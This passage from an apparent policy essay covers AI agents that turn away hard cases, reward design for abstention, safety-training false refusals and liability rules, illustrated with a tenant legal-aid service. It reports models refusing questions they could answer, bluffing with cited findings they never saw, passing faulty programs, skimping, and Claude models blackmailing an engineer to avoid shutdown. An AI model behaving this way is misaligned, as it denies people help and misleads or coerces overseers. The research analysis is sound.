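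The limit should instead apply to the profitable work, as it does for insurers under guaranteed issue. For example, the regulator could bar the assistant from accepting a larger share of easy requests than of hard ones. Agent B accepted 25% of its hard requests, so it could accept only 200 of its 800 easy ones and would lose 600 × 7.8 = 4,680 in profit. Accepting the other 150 hard requests would cost it only 360. A stubborn deployer might still turn away 600 people with simple problems, so a regulator should use this limit only where those people can get help elsewhere.

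Full suspension or withdrawal makes most sense for a company that falsifies its logs. Suppose an honest log gives the regulator a 90% chance of detecting a month's refusals, and deleting the refused requests cuts that to 5%. The sanction needed to deter those refusals would rise from 400 to 7,200. Falsification also undermines every milder sanction, because each depends on accurate records. Regulators of lawyers already concentrate on dishonesty. If a company were removed for false records, the regulator would not have to decide whether each refused case was too hard.

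## Training agents to take hard cases

A sanction can give a company a reason to stop its agent from turning people away, but the company still has to change the agent. If the cause is a routing rule, the company can rewrite it in an afternoon. A tendency the model learned in training is harder to remove, and the obvious method is to retrain the model with a different reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely.

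### The reward threshold

Suppose the grader gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for an error. A model with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p)λ on average if it answers, which is more than 0 only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

This is the decision rule from the first section with R = 1, L = λ and no cost of effort. At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the model does better by declining a case with p = 0.4. At λ = 0.5 the threshold is 33%, so the model does better by attempting the same case.

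Other terms in the reward also move the threshold. If the developer deducts c for the computing an attempt uses, the threshold rises to (λ + c)/(1 + λ). A deduction of 0.2 at λ = 0.5 raises it to 47%, so the model should decline the case after all. If the developer instead deducts an amount a for declining, the threshold falls to (λ − a)/(1 + λ). A deduction of 0.5 at λ = 1 lowers it from 50% to 25%.

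In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the basic version on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model was given school mathematics problems and could reply "I don't know". Before training, 70.1% of its answers were correct. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that it would stop answering once the penalty λ exceeded 0.701/0.299 = 2.34, where the threshold is 70.1%.

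| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the predicted value) | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times the predicted value) | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

Before training, the model had declined 2% of the problems. At the highest penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight earlier attempts. A model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering those. At the low penalties, it still answered most of the problems where its chance of success had been below the threshold. The penalty mainly changed how often the model answered, and did little to improve its choice of which problems to decline.

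In the run at λ = 2.93, the model kept answering even though the penalty was above 2.34, contrary to the simple prediction. Training had raised its accuracy past the required 75% within 40 steps (adjustments of the weights). This run also came closest to hard-case avoidance. The model declined 11% of the problems that it had previously solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the others. At λ = 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, short of the required 90%, before it stopped answering.

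### How a penalty for errors silences a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may give up on questions it can answer. The same weights control its willingness to answer every question, so training it to decline the ones it gets wrong also affects the ones it gets right. They prove that this would not happen in a model with an independent setting for each question.

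The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy trivia questions, which it usually answered correctly, and difficult ones, which it usually got wrong. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% on 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a second set of runs, they removed the reward signal from the difficult questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 100%, so the reward signal from the difficult questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

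A developer who trains an agent on more hard cases to make it better at them could instead teach it to refuse them all. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and the developer trains it at λ = 1. If half of the training cases are hard, its average success rate is 60%, and answering everything earns more than declining everything. If the developer raises the share of hard cases to 80%, the average falls to 42%, and declining everything earns more.

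Learning can then stop. A common training method samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If six of eight responses are wrong and two decline, the average at λ = 1 is −0.75. The two that decline score 0.75 above it, so the model becomes more likely to decline. Once all eight responses decline, each scores exactly the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

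In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an "abstention trap", in which a model learns to decline before it learns to find more of the answers. They sorted groups of responses from two models by content and found that most of the groups that affect how a model learns to decline had errors and refusals but no correct answer. Declining always looks better than the other responses in such a group, so the models learned to decline first.

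Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which should pull a silent model back toward answering. Che and colleagues show that the anchor fails when it is most needed. If the model answers with probability s, the reward signal and the anchor's pull both contain the factor s(1 − s), so both fade as s approaches zero. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.00002 when it answers one question in 50,000, as their silenced model did by the end.

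The developer may not notice that the model is becoming useless, because the average reward rises as the model declines more questions. At λ = 1, a model that answers everything with 40% accuracy earns −0.2 per question, while a model that declines everything earns 0. The developer should therefore also track how often the model answers questions that it is known to be able to solve.

The size of the penalty can also stop having an effect, because many versions of the training method divide each score by the spread of scores in the group. In a group with one error and seven refusals, the error's adjusted score is about −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 9. When refusals are common, the threshold therefore moves to 50% whatever λ the developer chose. A developer who set λ = 4.5 to make the model decline questions it has less than an 82% chance of getting right could end up with a model that learned to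 answer questions it gets right 60% of the time.

Gao and colleagues describe the trap as irreversible, which is slightly too strong. In one run by Che and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering by the tenth step and started again about 6,000 steps later. Few developers would keep training for that long in the hope of a recovery.

Che and colleagues also chose a mixture on which answering everything lost points, and they made the model decide in its first word whether to answer. They note that other researchers have trained models at λ = 1 without runaway refusal. But when Gao and colleagues tried that setting on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the model declined 83% of factual questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 23% to 12%.

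### How free errors teach bluffing

With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, so guessing is never worse than declining. Gao and colleagues trained the same two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The Qwen model declined 32.5% of the questions before training and none afterward.

The search agent Search-R1 went through similar training, which rewarded it for matching the correct answer and never for answering "unknown". In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave Search-R1 and other agents 557 questions after deleting the passages that contained the answers from the agents' search index. Search-R1 declined none of the questions. When the search tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, Search-R1 searched more but still declined fewer than 1% of the questions, and about 94% of its final answers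 were wrong. In 72% of those failures, Search-R1 cited a finding in its reasoning that it had never seen.

Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, declined more than 90% of the questions after the same message from the tool. Search-R1 and Qwen3-8B differ in more than their rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but the results of Gao and colleagues support the same conclusion. A low refusal rate does not always mean bluffing. Claude Opus 5.5 declined fewer than 5% of the questions after the same message, but answered over 40% of them correctly from memory.

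An agent like Search-R1 would pass an audit that counted only refusals, because it would accept a four-year rent dispute, then invent a deadline and close the case. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested already tended to attempt too much, so a developer who simply removed the penalty for errors could make the problem worse.

A model can also bluff by giving a verdict that nobody checks. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a short program was correct. A model that called the program correct received a small, certain reward, because tests cannot prove a program correct. It could earn a larger reward by calling the program faulty, but only if it supplied an input on which the program failed.

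In one run, the reward was 0.3 for calling a program correct and 0.388 for reporting a fault with evidence that held up. The model's evidence held up only 73.5% of the time, so an honest fault report earned about 0.285 on average. The model had recognized 66% of the faulty programs before training, but this small difference in reward was enough that by the twentieth step it called every faulty program correct.

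An agent that can't refuse hard cases may skimp on them instead. A housing assistant that has to accept every dispute could read the file quickly and tell the tenant that there are no grounds for a claim. If the grader can't check that verdict but rewards a tidy closing message, the assistant is sure of a reward for little work, while a real search for grounds takes longer and may fail.

A model that has learned to bluff may still be able to tell true claims from false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov examined such models on a set of logic puzzles and found that the models' internal activity still differed between the two. Training had changed the models' answers more than their grasp of the problem, so a better reward could perhaps restore the honest answers.

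### Rewards that vary with difficulty

One way to avoid both silence and bluffing is to reward refusals only when the model cannot solve the question. Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, samples a group of responses to each question and counts the question as solvable if at least one is correct. On solvable questions, correct answers earn 1, and errors and refusals both lose 1. On other questions, refusals earn 1 and errors lose 1.

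The training has two stages. In the first, correct answers score 1 and all other responses score 0 on part of the data, so a group containing only errors and refusals has equal scores and does not train the model to refuse. In the second, all the data use the KARL reward, which turns persistent errors into refusals.

The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on factual questions.

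| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for correct, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 for correct, 0 for declining, −1 for an error | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gives more correct answers than the fixed penalty, with only slightly more errors. Compared with the model that never declines, its rate of correct answers is 13.6 points lower and its error rate is 27 points lower. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if an error does at least half as much harm as a correct answer does good. An error surely does that much harm on a medical question, but probably not in a letter that might win a tenant a refund and at worst gets no reply.

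The test for solvability is also more likely to mistake a hard case for an unsolvable one when the agent already avoids hard cases. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of long rent disputes. If it attempts one eight times, the chance that every attempt fails is about 6%. If it declines six times and attempts it only twice, the chance that both attempts fail is 49%, and when they do, the training rewards the agent for declining. A developer could prevent this by judging difficulty from attempts in which the agent cannot decline, like the reruns in the audit.

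Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the training signal more gradually. They point out that rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer make answering worthwhile above the same 50% chance of success for every question. Their method estimates the success rate p from the sampled responses that attempt an answer, and adds 1 − 2p to the training signal for declining. Declining therefore loses 0.5 if three of four attempts succeed and gains 0.5 if only one does. They add this term after comparing the responses with the group's average, because an earlier version that changed the reward itself weakened the signal for rare correct answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

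The improvement was small. The method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of test questions, and each result came from a single training run.

Both methods discourage needless refusals of easy cases, but they reward the model for declining hard ones. That suits trivia, where a wrong answer misleads and declining does little harm. But the same reward would teach a housing assistant to turn away the disputes this training is meant to make it accept.

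For such an agent, the developer should vary the penalty λ with the harm failure would do, not with how likely failure is. If a dispute has a 30% chance of success and a failed attempt leaves the tenant no worse off, any λ below 0.43 makes an attempt worthwhile. If failure would bar the tenant from bringing another claim, λ should be much higher. The developer could instead raise the reward for success on hard cases. At λ = 1, the reward must exceed 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 to make a case with p = 0.3 worth attempting, which is the same kind of supplement a payer would offer a human provider.

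### Generous rewards first, strict rewards later

A reward that is too strict for a model at first may suit it once it has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov used this idea to design a schedule for their logic puzzles, which list facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion follows from them. When the conclusion does not follow, the model can claim without proof that it does and receive a reward of 0.6. If it honestly answers that the conclusion does not follow, it must list everything that does, and it receives 0.831 if the list passes a check.

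On the harder puzzles, the model's lists passed 66% of the time, so the honest answer earned about 0.55 on average, less than the bluff. Before training, the model gave the honest answer on 94% of these puzzles. After 160 steps with this reward, it did so on between 20% and 47% of them in three runs.

In the alternative schedule, the first stage rewarded only answers that passed the check. This raised the model's success rate to 77%. At that rate, the honest answer scores about 0.64 under the stricter reward. The researchers then switched to that reward, and after another 160 steps the model still gave the honest answer on 78% to 82% of the puzzles.

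Part of the benefit comes from checking the lists. The researchers also trained the original model without this check, rewarding honest answers at random at the same average rate. Honest answers fell almost to zero in all three runs. Random rewards gave the model no reason to improve its lists, so honesty never became worthwhile.

A developer should switch to the final reward only once the model succeeds often enough to make honest work worthwhile under that reward. For example, if the final reward uses λ = 3, which requires 75% accuracy, and the agent starts at 70%, the developer could begin at λ = 1 and raise λ to 3 once accuracy passes 75%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try this schedule on their abstention task, but KARL's two stages follow a similar plan.

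Rewarding fault reports too heavily causes a different error. When the researchers set the average reward for reporting a fault at three times the reward for calling a program correct, the models began to call more sound programs faulty. One model recognized 80% of the sound programs before training but only 45% afterward. When the reward for reporting a fault was only twice as high, it still recognized 79%. In another run, they trained the same model only on faulty programs, and within 30 steps it was calling every sound program faulty.

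A developer who trains an agent only on cases it should accept takes a similar risk. The agent could learn to accept everything, including requests for forged rent receipts. The training data should include plenty of requests the agent should decline, and the reward for accepting hard cases should only moderately exceed the break-even value.

### Scoring confidence separately

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to decline. It must answer every question and report its confidence, which is its estimated chance of being right. Because it always answers during training, it cannot stop learning by declining every question. After training, the deployer sets a minimum confidence below which the model declines.

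The grader scores the model's reported confidence c as 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. A model that is right 30% of the time gets its best average score by reporting 30%.

By itself, this score would reward a model for deliberately failing hard cases and admitting that it would fail. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average. If it deliberately got every such question wrong and reported zero confidence, it would score 1. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a separate reward for correct answers, which must be worth more than 1 point. With a 2-point reward, trying earns 0.6 + 0.79 = 1.39 on average, compared with 1 for deliberate failure.

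When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained this way on the same mixture that had made it stop answering, the share of questions on which its confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 94% accuracy in a single run.

However, the researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the models' internal activity, rather than training the models to state it. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence depends more on how committed it is to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

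The method would also help an auditor, because it makes the threshold for declining a number in the deployer's settings, whereas an ordinary agent's threshold is hidden in its weights. If the deployer raised the threshold from 30% to 90% to improve the agent's resolution rate, the auditor could see the change and count the cases excluded by it. The auditor could also have a copy of the agent attempt the cases with a reported confidence of 30% and check whether it succeeded about 30% of the time.

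### Training against false refusals

The repairs so far address refusals caused by a reward based on success or failure. They would not fix overly broad safety rules, which also cause wrongful refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) looks for the source of this second problem in the examples used to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. These usually begin with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explain the danger. A model may learn to connect the phrase with alarming words rather than harmful intentions. For example, one model in the study refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

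The study trained several models on different versions of the same 256 safety examples, mixed with ordinary instructions, and then tested them on two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous and two sets of harmful ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Form of the safety examples | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
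| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% and 54% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Dropping the stock phrase greatly reduced false refusals. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable. That is fair for Llama on one of the sets of harmful requests but a little generous on the other, where the share of requests answered rose from 2% to 6%. For Mistral, it rose from 0% to 6%. These increases are small next to the gain in helpfulness, but a developer whose agent handles dangerous subjects might not accept them.

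A response that gives only a reason can leave the user unsure whether the agent has declined, and the model clause for a duty to serve requires the agent to say promptly when it declines. One compromise is to train the agent on examples that give the reason first and the refusal last (second row of the table). The agent still declines openly, and it makes fewer false refusals than one trained on the usual order.

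Better safety examples would probably not help an agent that avoids long disputes to protect its score, so the developer should run the matched-task test before choosing a fix.

### Does the training carry over to new cases?

Most of these training experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind the leading commercial agents. Nearly all the tasks that rewarded correct answers had an answer key. A program can quickly check an arithmetic answer or a counterexample, but there is no answer key for a letter to a landlord. A developer would need a substitute, such as ratings by housing lawyers or another model. Che and colleagues warn that their confidence score becomes less reliable if a model judging the answers gives credit for hedged ones.

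Even if the training works on the cases it covers, the agent may behave differently on others. An agent trained to accept long rent disputes might still turn away complicated appeals over housing benefits. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with hard-case avoidance, but Anthropic has tested it for another kind of misbehavior.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude models sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

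In a very different set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the assistant itself had nothing to gain or lose. Training on these examples reduced misbehavior about as much as training on the best set of test-like dilemmas, with roughly one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. Training on the test-like dilemmas had improved the test result but not behavior on separate audits.

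The quality of the reasoning mattered. When the researchers had Claude revise each piece of advice to fit the principles in its constitution, the rate of misbehavior was about 1%, compared with 19% without the revision. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

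Research on blackmail and sabotage suggests training agents for hard cases with examples that explain why a difficult client deserves help, what makes a refusal proper, and why a quick, useless answer is no substitute for a proper refusal. The examples could include advice to a lawyer who is tempted to drop a weak but valid claim. This is an inference from that research, and a model could respond differently when the temptation is only to save effort.

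The developer should also test the agent on subjects missing from the training data. For example, it could train the agent on rent disputes, test it on benefit appeals, and compare acceptance and success rates on both. If the agent accepted 80% of hard rent disputes but only 30% of equally hard appeals, it would have learned a rule only about rent disputes. An auditor should also keep its test cases secret. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in a test makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

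Later training could undo the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model harmless. In separate work on automating alignment training, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A customer service vendor would be doing that kind of training if it took a well-trained model and rewarded it for billed resolutions.

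Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage cheating. If an agent scores higher whenever it declines a hard case or closes it with a useless answer, the developer has to correct that reward first, because lessons about good values cannot be expected to outweigh it.

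## Choosing between training and later sanctions

A regulator could require a developer to correct such a reward and test the agent before release. Or it could let the agent start work and penalize the companies responsible if it turns away hard cases. Economists have long compared these two approaches as ways to prevent accidents.

### Rules in advance or liability afterward

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; journal version 1984) named four factors that should decide between liability and safety regulation: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm it causes, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer.

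A companion paper turns the first three factors into a model. In it, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lets a company spend x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants to minimize x + p(x)h. A company that faces only liability minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where q is the chance that someone sues and y is what the company owns. It spends too little on care if it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay in full. A regulator can order more care, but doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them.

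Suppose half of all AI services resemble the furniture shop, whose wrongful refusals could do $4,000 of harm, and half resemble the tenants' assistant, whose refusals could do $196,000. Spending x thousand dollars on prevention cuts the chance of harm to 1/(1 + x). The ideal spending is $1,000 for the shop and $13,000 for the assistant, but the best single standard for both is $9,000. The table shows the average cost per service, including prevention and expected harm, if every service can pay.

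| Chance of a claim | Liability only | One standard for all | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $37,900 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| 25% | $19,000 | $19,000 | $18,500 |
| 100% | $15,000 | $19,000 | $15,000 |

Liability works badly when claims are rare and perfectly when they are certain. In between, combining liability with the regulator's standard works best. When the chance of a claim is 25%, the regulator can lower the standard from $9,000 to $1,000, because the risk of claims already leads the tenants' assistant to spend $6,000.

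### The four factors applied to hard cases

Later sanctions can be based on better knowledge than training, at least for deciding how many cases an agent should accept. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) tested language models that screened tenants for legal aid programs in Missouri. They wrote 16 stories of housing trouble and applied each program's intake rules to them. Under those rules, the St. Louis and mid-Missouri programs should each have accepted eight of the tenants immediately, but the Kansas City program only two. A regulator that required every agent to accept half of such requests would have forced Kansas City to take cases outside its rules. The rules can also change from week to week as grants begin and end.

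A regulator's one advantage in knowledge is that it can compare companies. If 40 services all begin to refuse benefit appeals after the same model update, the regulator can see the pattern, even though each service may think the problem is its own.

Ability to pay matters little for a large developer but a lot for a small deployer. If the tenants' assistant belonged to a charity with $30,000, the charity would act as if its refusals could do only $30,000 of harm. Even if claims were certain, it would spend about $4,500 on prevention instead of $13,000.

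The strongest argument for rules in advance is that companies may escape lawsuits. A tenant who loses a 30% chance of recovering a $2,000 deposit has lost $600 on average, which is too little to sue over. The tenant may also never learn that the agent could have helped. Shavell notes that companies can escape suit when harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace, and the harm from wrongful refusals is often both. Regular audits would change this, because an authority that finds most wrongful refusals can impose fines without waiting for tenants to sue.

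Liability is often cheaper to administer than regulation, because lawsuits cost money only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to test careful companies too. The difference is smaller for AI agents because automated tests are cheap to repeat. But paying lawyers to judge the results is expensive, so a regulator should keep the pre-release test short and save detailed reviews for services whose acceptance rates fall.

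Together, the factors support a modest minimum standard before release and sanctions based on audits afterward. But Shavell's model has only one kind of harm, whereas an agent can do harm either by refusing a case or by handling it badly. If the law penalizes only bad handling, increasing liability will lead agents to refuse more cases.

A New York bill would make companies liable for damages when their chatbots give "substantive" legal advice, even if they disclose that the chatbot isn't a lawyer. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026. In Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), the lawyer Oliver Roberts predicts that companies would cut back on legal help, which would mostly hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for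 AI?* makes a similar prediction about developers, who face nearly 100 liability cases by one count. Roberts and FIRE, a free-speech group, both oppose broad liability, and neither offers evidence that refusals have already risen.

### Why control of training does not settle the matter

A developer can change a model's behavior more thoroughly than any fine can, which might be a reason to hold the developer responsible for every wrongful refusal. Roberts criticizes the New York bill for exempting developers who license their models to others, since these developers often control how the models behave.

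The developer may profit when its agent avoids hard cases. If it charges a flat monthly fee, long cases use more computing and bring in no extra money. If it charges per resolution, as Fin's developer does, it may earn more from quick answers. A rule that left the choice of training reward entirely to the developer would rely on a company with a conflict of interest.

The deployer may also cause the refusals. Even if a developer trains a model to accept long rent disputes, a deployer could divert them all with one routing rule. Courts already hold deployers responsible for some of their chatbots' failures. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) describes a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for itself, and the tribunal rejected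 this. That customer could show the tribunal a wrong answer, but a person whom an agent turns away may have no such evidence.

New kinds of hard case appear after an agent is released. A city may pass a new rent law, or a landlord may start using contracts that the agent's developer never saw. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules set in advance can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, and that scholars have neglected the question of who should remedy them.

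### Which company each remedy should bind

If developers and deployers don't know in advance which of them will have to pay, each may leave the repair to the other. The rule should therefore assign responsibility for each cause to whoever can fix it.

| Cause | Typical sign | Whom to bind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Many deployers of one version see similar refusals | Developer | Test before release, correct the reward, warn deployers |
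| Instructions or routing | One deployer refuses far more than others using the same version | Deployer | Duty to serve, audit, fine |
| Contract | Refusals or skimping increase when the payment terms change | The payer and the company it pays | New prices and a stricter definition of success |

A new Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), divides responsibility in a similar way. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and health care. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and material updates. Deployers must tell people about an adverse decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by someone with the power to overturn it. Both must keep compliance records for at least three years. The law's definition of an adverse outcome includes denying someone a service, so it covers refusals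 more clearly than Senator Warner's draft does.

In discrimination suits, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each is to blame. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended or agreed to. The law also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a large developer can't shift its share onto a small charity.

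The law has no general rule against cream-skimming, and its list of covered areas omits legal help, though a city's own service might count as an essential government service. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify people and review decisions. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), but the legislature funded less than half of one extra post. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the law applies from January 1, 2027, but that a court order has paused enforcement while xAI, an AI developer, challenges it. In Shavell's terms, q may be small even though the penalty is large.

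Dividing blame requires evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts assign liability by reconstructing how a person and an AI system interacted. It concedes that strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, compensates victims better when such evidence is unavailable. In cases of wrongful refusal, the deployer usually keeps the logs, so it should bear the full penalty if the logs are missing.

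### A service for tenants, from start to finish

Suppose a city hires a company to run an agent that screens tenants' requests for legal help and handles the cases it accepts. The city pays the company $10 for each case resolved. The company rents the model from a developer. The developer is responsible for the weights, the company for the instructions, and the city and the company for the contract. Each month, 800 tenants bring easy disputes, which the agent resolves 90% of the time, and 200 bring hard ones, which it resolves 30% of the time if it works properly. All figures are invented.

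#### The test before release

The city should start with a small trial. Students at Stanford Law School planned to test a housing intake agent on sample data, then with legal aid staff, and then in a limited pilot. According to Stanford Law School (2026), its legal help tools were still not ready for the public that summer.

Housing lawyers should label the test cases using the city's intake rules. The test could include 200 hard disputes, 200 easy ones and 100 requests that the agent should decline. To pass, the agent must accept at least 70% of the hard disputes and refuse every request for a forged document. An agent that would accept 80% of hard disputes in the long run would almost certainly pass, and one that would accept 60% would almost certainly fail. The pass mark is set below the 85% the city hopes for because later audits will add pressure to improve.

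Models can screen tenants without refusing many by mistake. In Steenhuis and Westermann's experiment, only three of the eight models' 384 answers wrongly turned a tenant away. Another 49 wrongly accepted one, and 83 asked an unnecessary question. The models had instructions to avoid wrongful refusals above all, and nobody paid their suppliers by result. The city should also count unnecessary questions, because a tenant with a long dispute may give up if asked too many.

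#### The duty and the payment rule

The model clause from the section on duties to serve would bind the company. The city should define the subject as "disputes between tenants and landlords", so that the company can't limit the service to simple disputes.

The payment rule needs more work, as legal aid in England illustrates. Public Law Project's *How Immigration Legal Aid is Paid* (2026) argues that fixed fees reward lawyers for taking quick, predictable cases. Lawyers can bill by the hour once a case passes a threshold, but this gives them reason to avoid cases that would fall just below it, or to stretch them. The *HPCDS impact assessment* (2022), for example, considered a threshold of three times the fixed fee for housing advice. With a £100 fee, £290 of work would then earn £100, while £300 of work would earn £300.

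The city could instead set a higher price for cases that an independent grader marks as hard. Suppose proper work on a hard dispute costs the company $12, including a paralegal's check of the documents. A quick answer costs $1 and resolves 10% of such disputes. The company's average profit per hard dispute would be:

| Price per hard case resolved | Proper work | Quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$9 | $0 |
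| $40 | $0 | $3 |
| $60 | $6 | $5 |

At the break-even price of $40, the company would earn more by skimping. Proper work is more profitable only above $55, so the city pays $60.

As in the earlier pricing examples, the company would still gain by picking the more promising hard disputes. It would lose $6 on each dispute with only a 10% chance of success, so the duty to serve and the minimum level of effort have to protect the tenants in those disputes.

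The city should also pay a small fee for every request screened, whatever the decision. The Law Society's *Housing legal aid* reports that firms can't always recover the cost of screening clients or dealing with complex ones. An operator that couldn't recover these costs would have a reason to decide on a request before its agent had read a long file.

#### The audit, published figures and sanction

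An outside auditor checks the logs each month and reruns declined cases. Outcomes come from court records, landlords' payments and follow-up calls, so a tenant who falls silent does not count as a success. The city must keep the records long enough for these checks. A pending New Jersey bill would bar keeping chat logs for more than two years, according to Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). Under such a limit, evidence in a slow case could be deleted before the case ends.

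Every quarter, the city publishes a report card that covers everyone who asked for help. The city should not set a single target for success. The Legal Aid Agency's *CLA 2018 Annex 5 KPIs* (2018), part of a contract for legal advice, triggers action against a provider if fewer than half of its closed cases end well. A service that took only this city's hard disputes would resolve 30% of them and miss that threshold, however well it worked.

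The sanction is a $20 fine for each wrongful refusal or neglected case. On one of the least promising disputes, the company saves $6 by refusing and gains about $7 by skimping. If the auditor catches 90% of the refusals and 40% of the skimping, the fine must exceed about $7 to deter refusing and about $18 to deter skimping, so $20 deters both. The company pays a deposit when the contract begins, in case it can't pay the fines later.

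### When acceptance of hard cases falls

Suppose the agent accepts 85% of hard disputes in February and 60% in March. With 200 disputes a month, a five-point fall could be chance, but a 25-point fall almost certainly isn't. The city should respond in this order:

1. Send the tenants whom the agent declined to a caseworker, starting with those who have a hearing soon.
2. Check whether the intake rules, the grading or the mix of requests changed.
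3. Rerun the same requests with the old and new model versions, instructions and payment terms, changing one at a time.
4. Have the responsible party undo the change, and restore the old version or instructions while it works on a better one.
5. Test the repair on new cases, including some that the agent should decline.
6. Fine the responsible party, and increase the penalty if it hid the change or repeats it.

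The order puts tenants first and punishment last, because an early fine might fall on the wrong company. Legal aid contracts are a precedent for gradual pressure. The Legal Action Group explains that a firm that misses targets can face more audits and have the misses counted against it when it bids for new work.

#### A failure the package catches

In March, the company started sending tenants with more than 30 pages of documents to a form that asks for a summary. Most of these tenants never completed it. The long files mostly came from the least promising disputes, so the agent's success rate on accepted cases rose from 79% to 83%, which would have looked like an improvement to a city that checked nothing else.

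The audit counts requests on arrival, so it finds 50 more refusals than in February. The developer had also updated the model that month, and the company blames the update. The auditor reruns the 200 hard disputes in all four combinations:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 85% accepted | 65% accepted |
| New model version | 80% accepted | 60% accepted |

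The new instructions explain 20 of the 25 points and the update explains five. If the city divides fault as Colorado does, the company owes $800 of the $1,000 fine and the developer owes $200. That is a small sum for the developer, but the five-point decline from its update may affect every other service that uses the model. The city should therefore report the finding to the developer and to any regulator that can compare services. Fault can be divided this way only because the two changes don't interact. If the new instructions had caused refusals only in the new version of the model, the companies' shares of the fault would be harder to determine.

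#### A failure the package misses

In June, the city passes an ordinance that lets tenants withhold rent when a landlord ignores certain repairs. The ordinance gives six tenants a month a defense against eviction that was not in the model's training data. The agent accepts their cases and does the required work, but wrongly tells them they have no defense.

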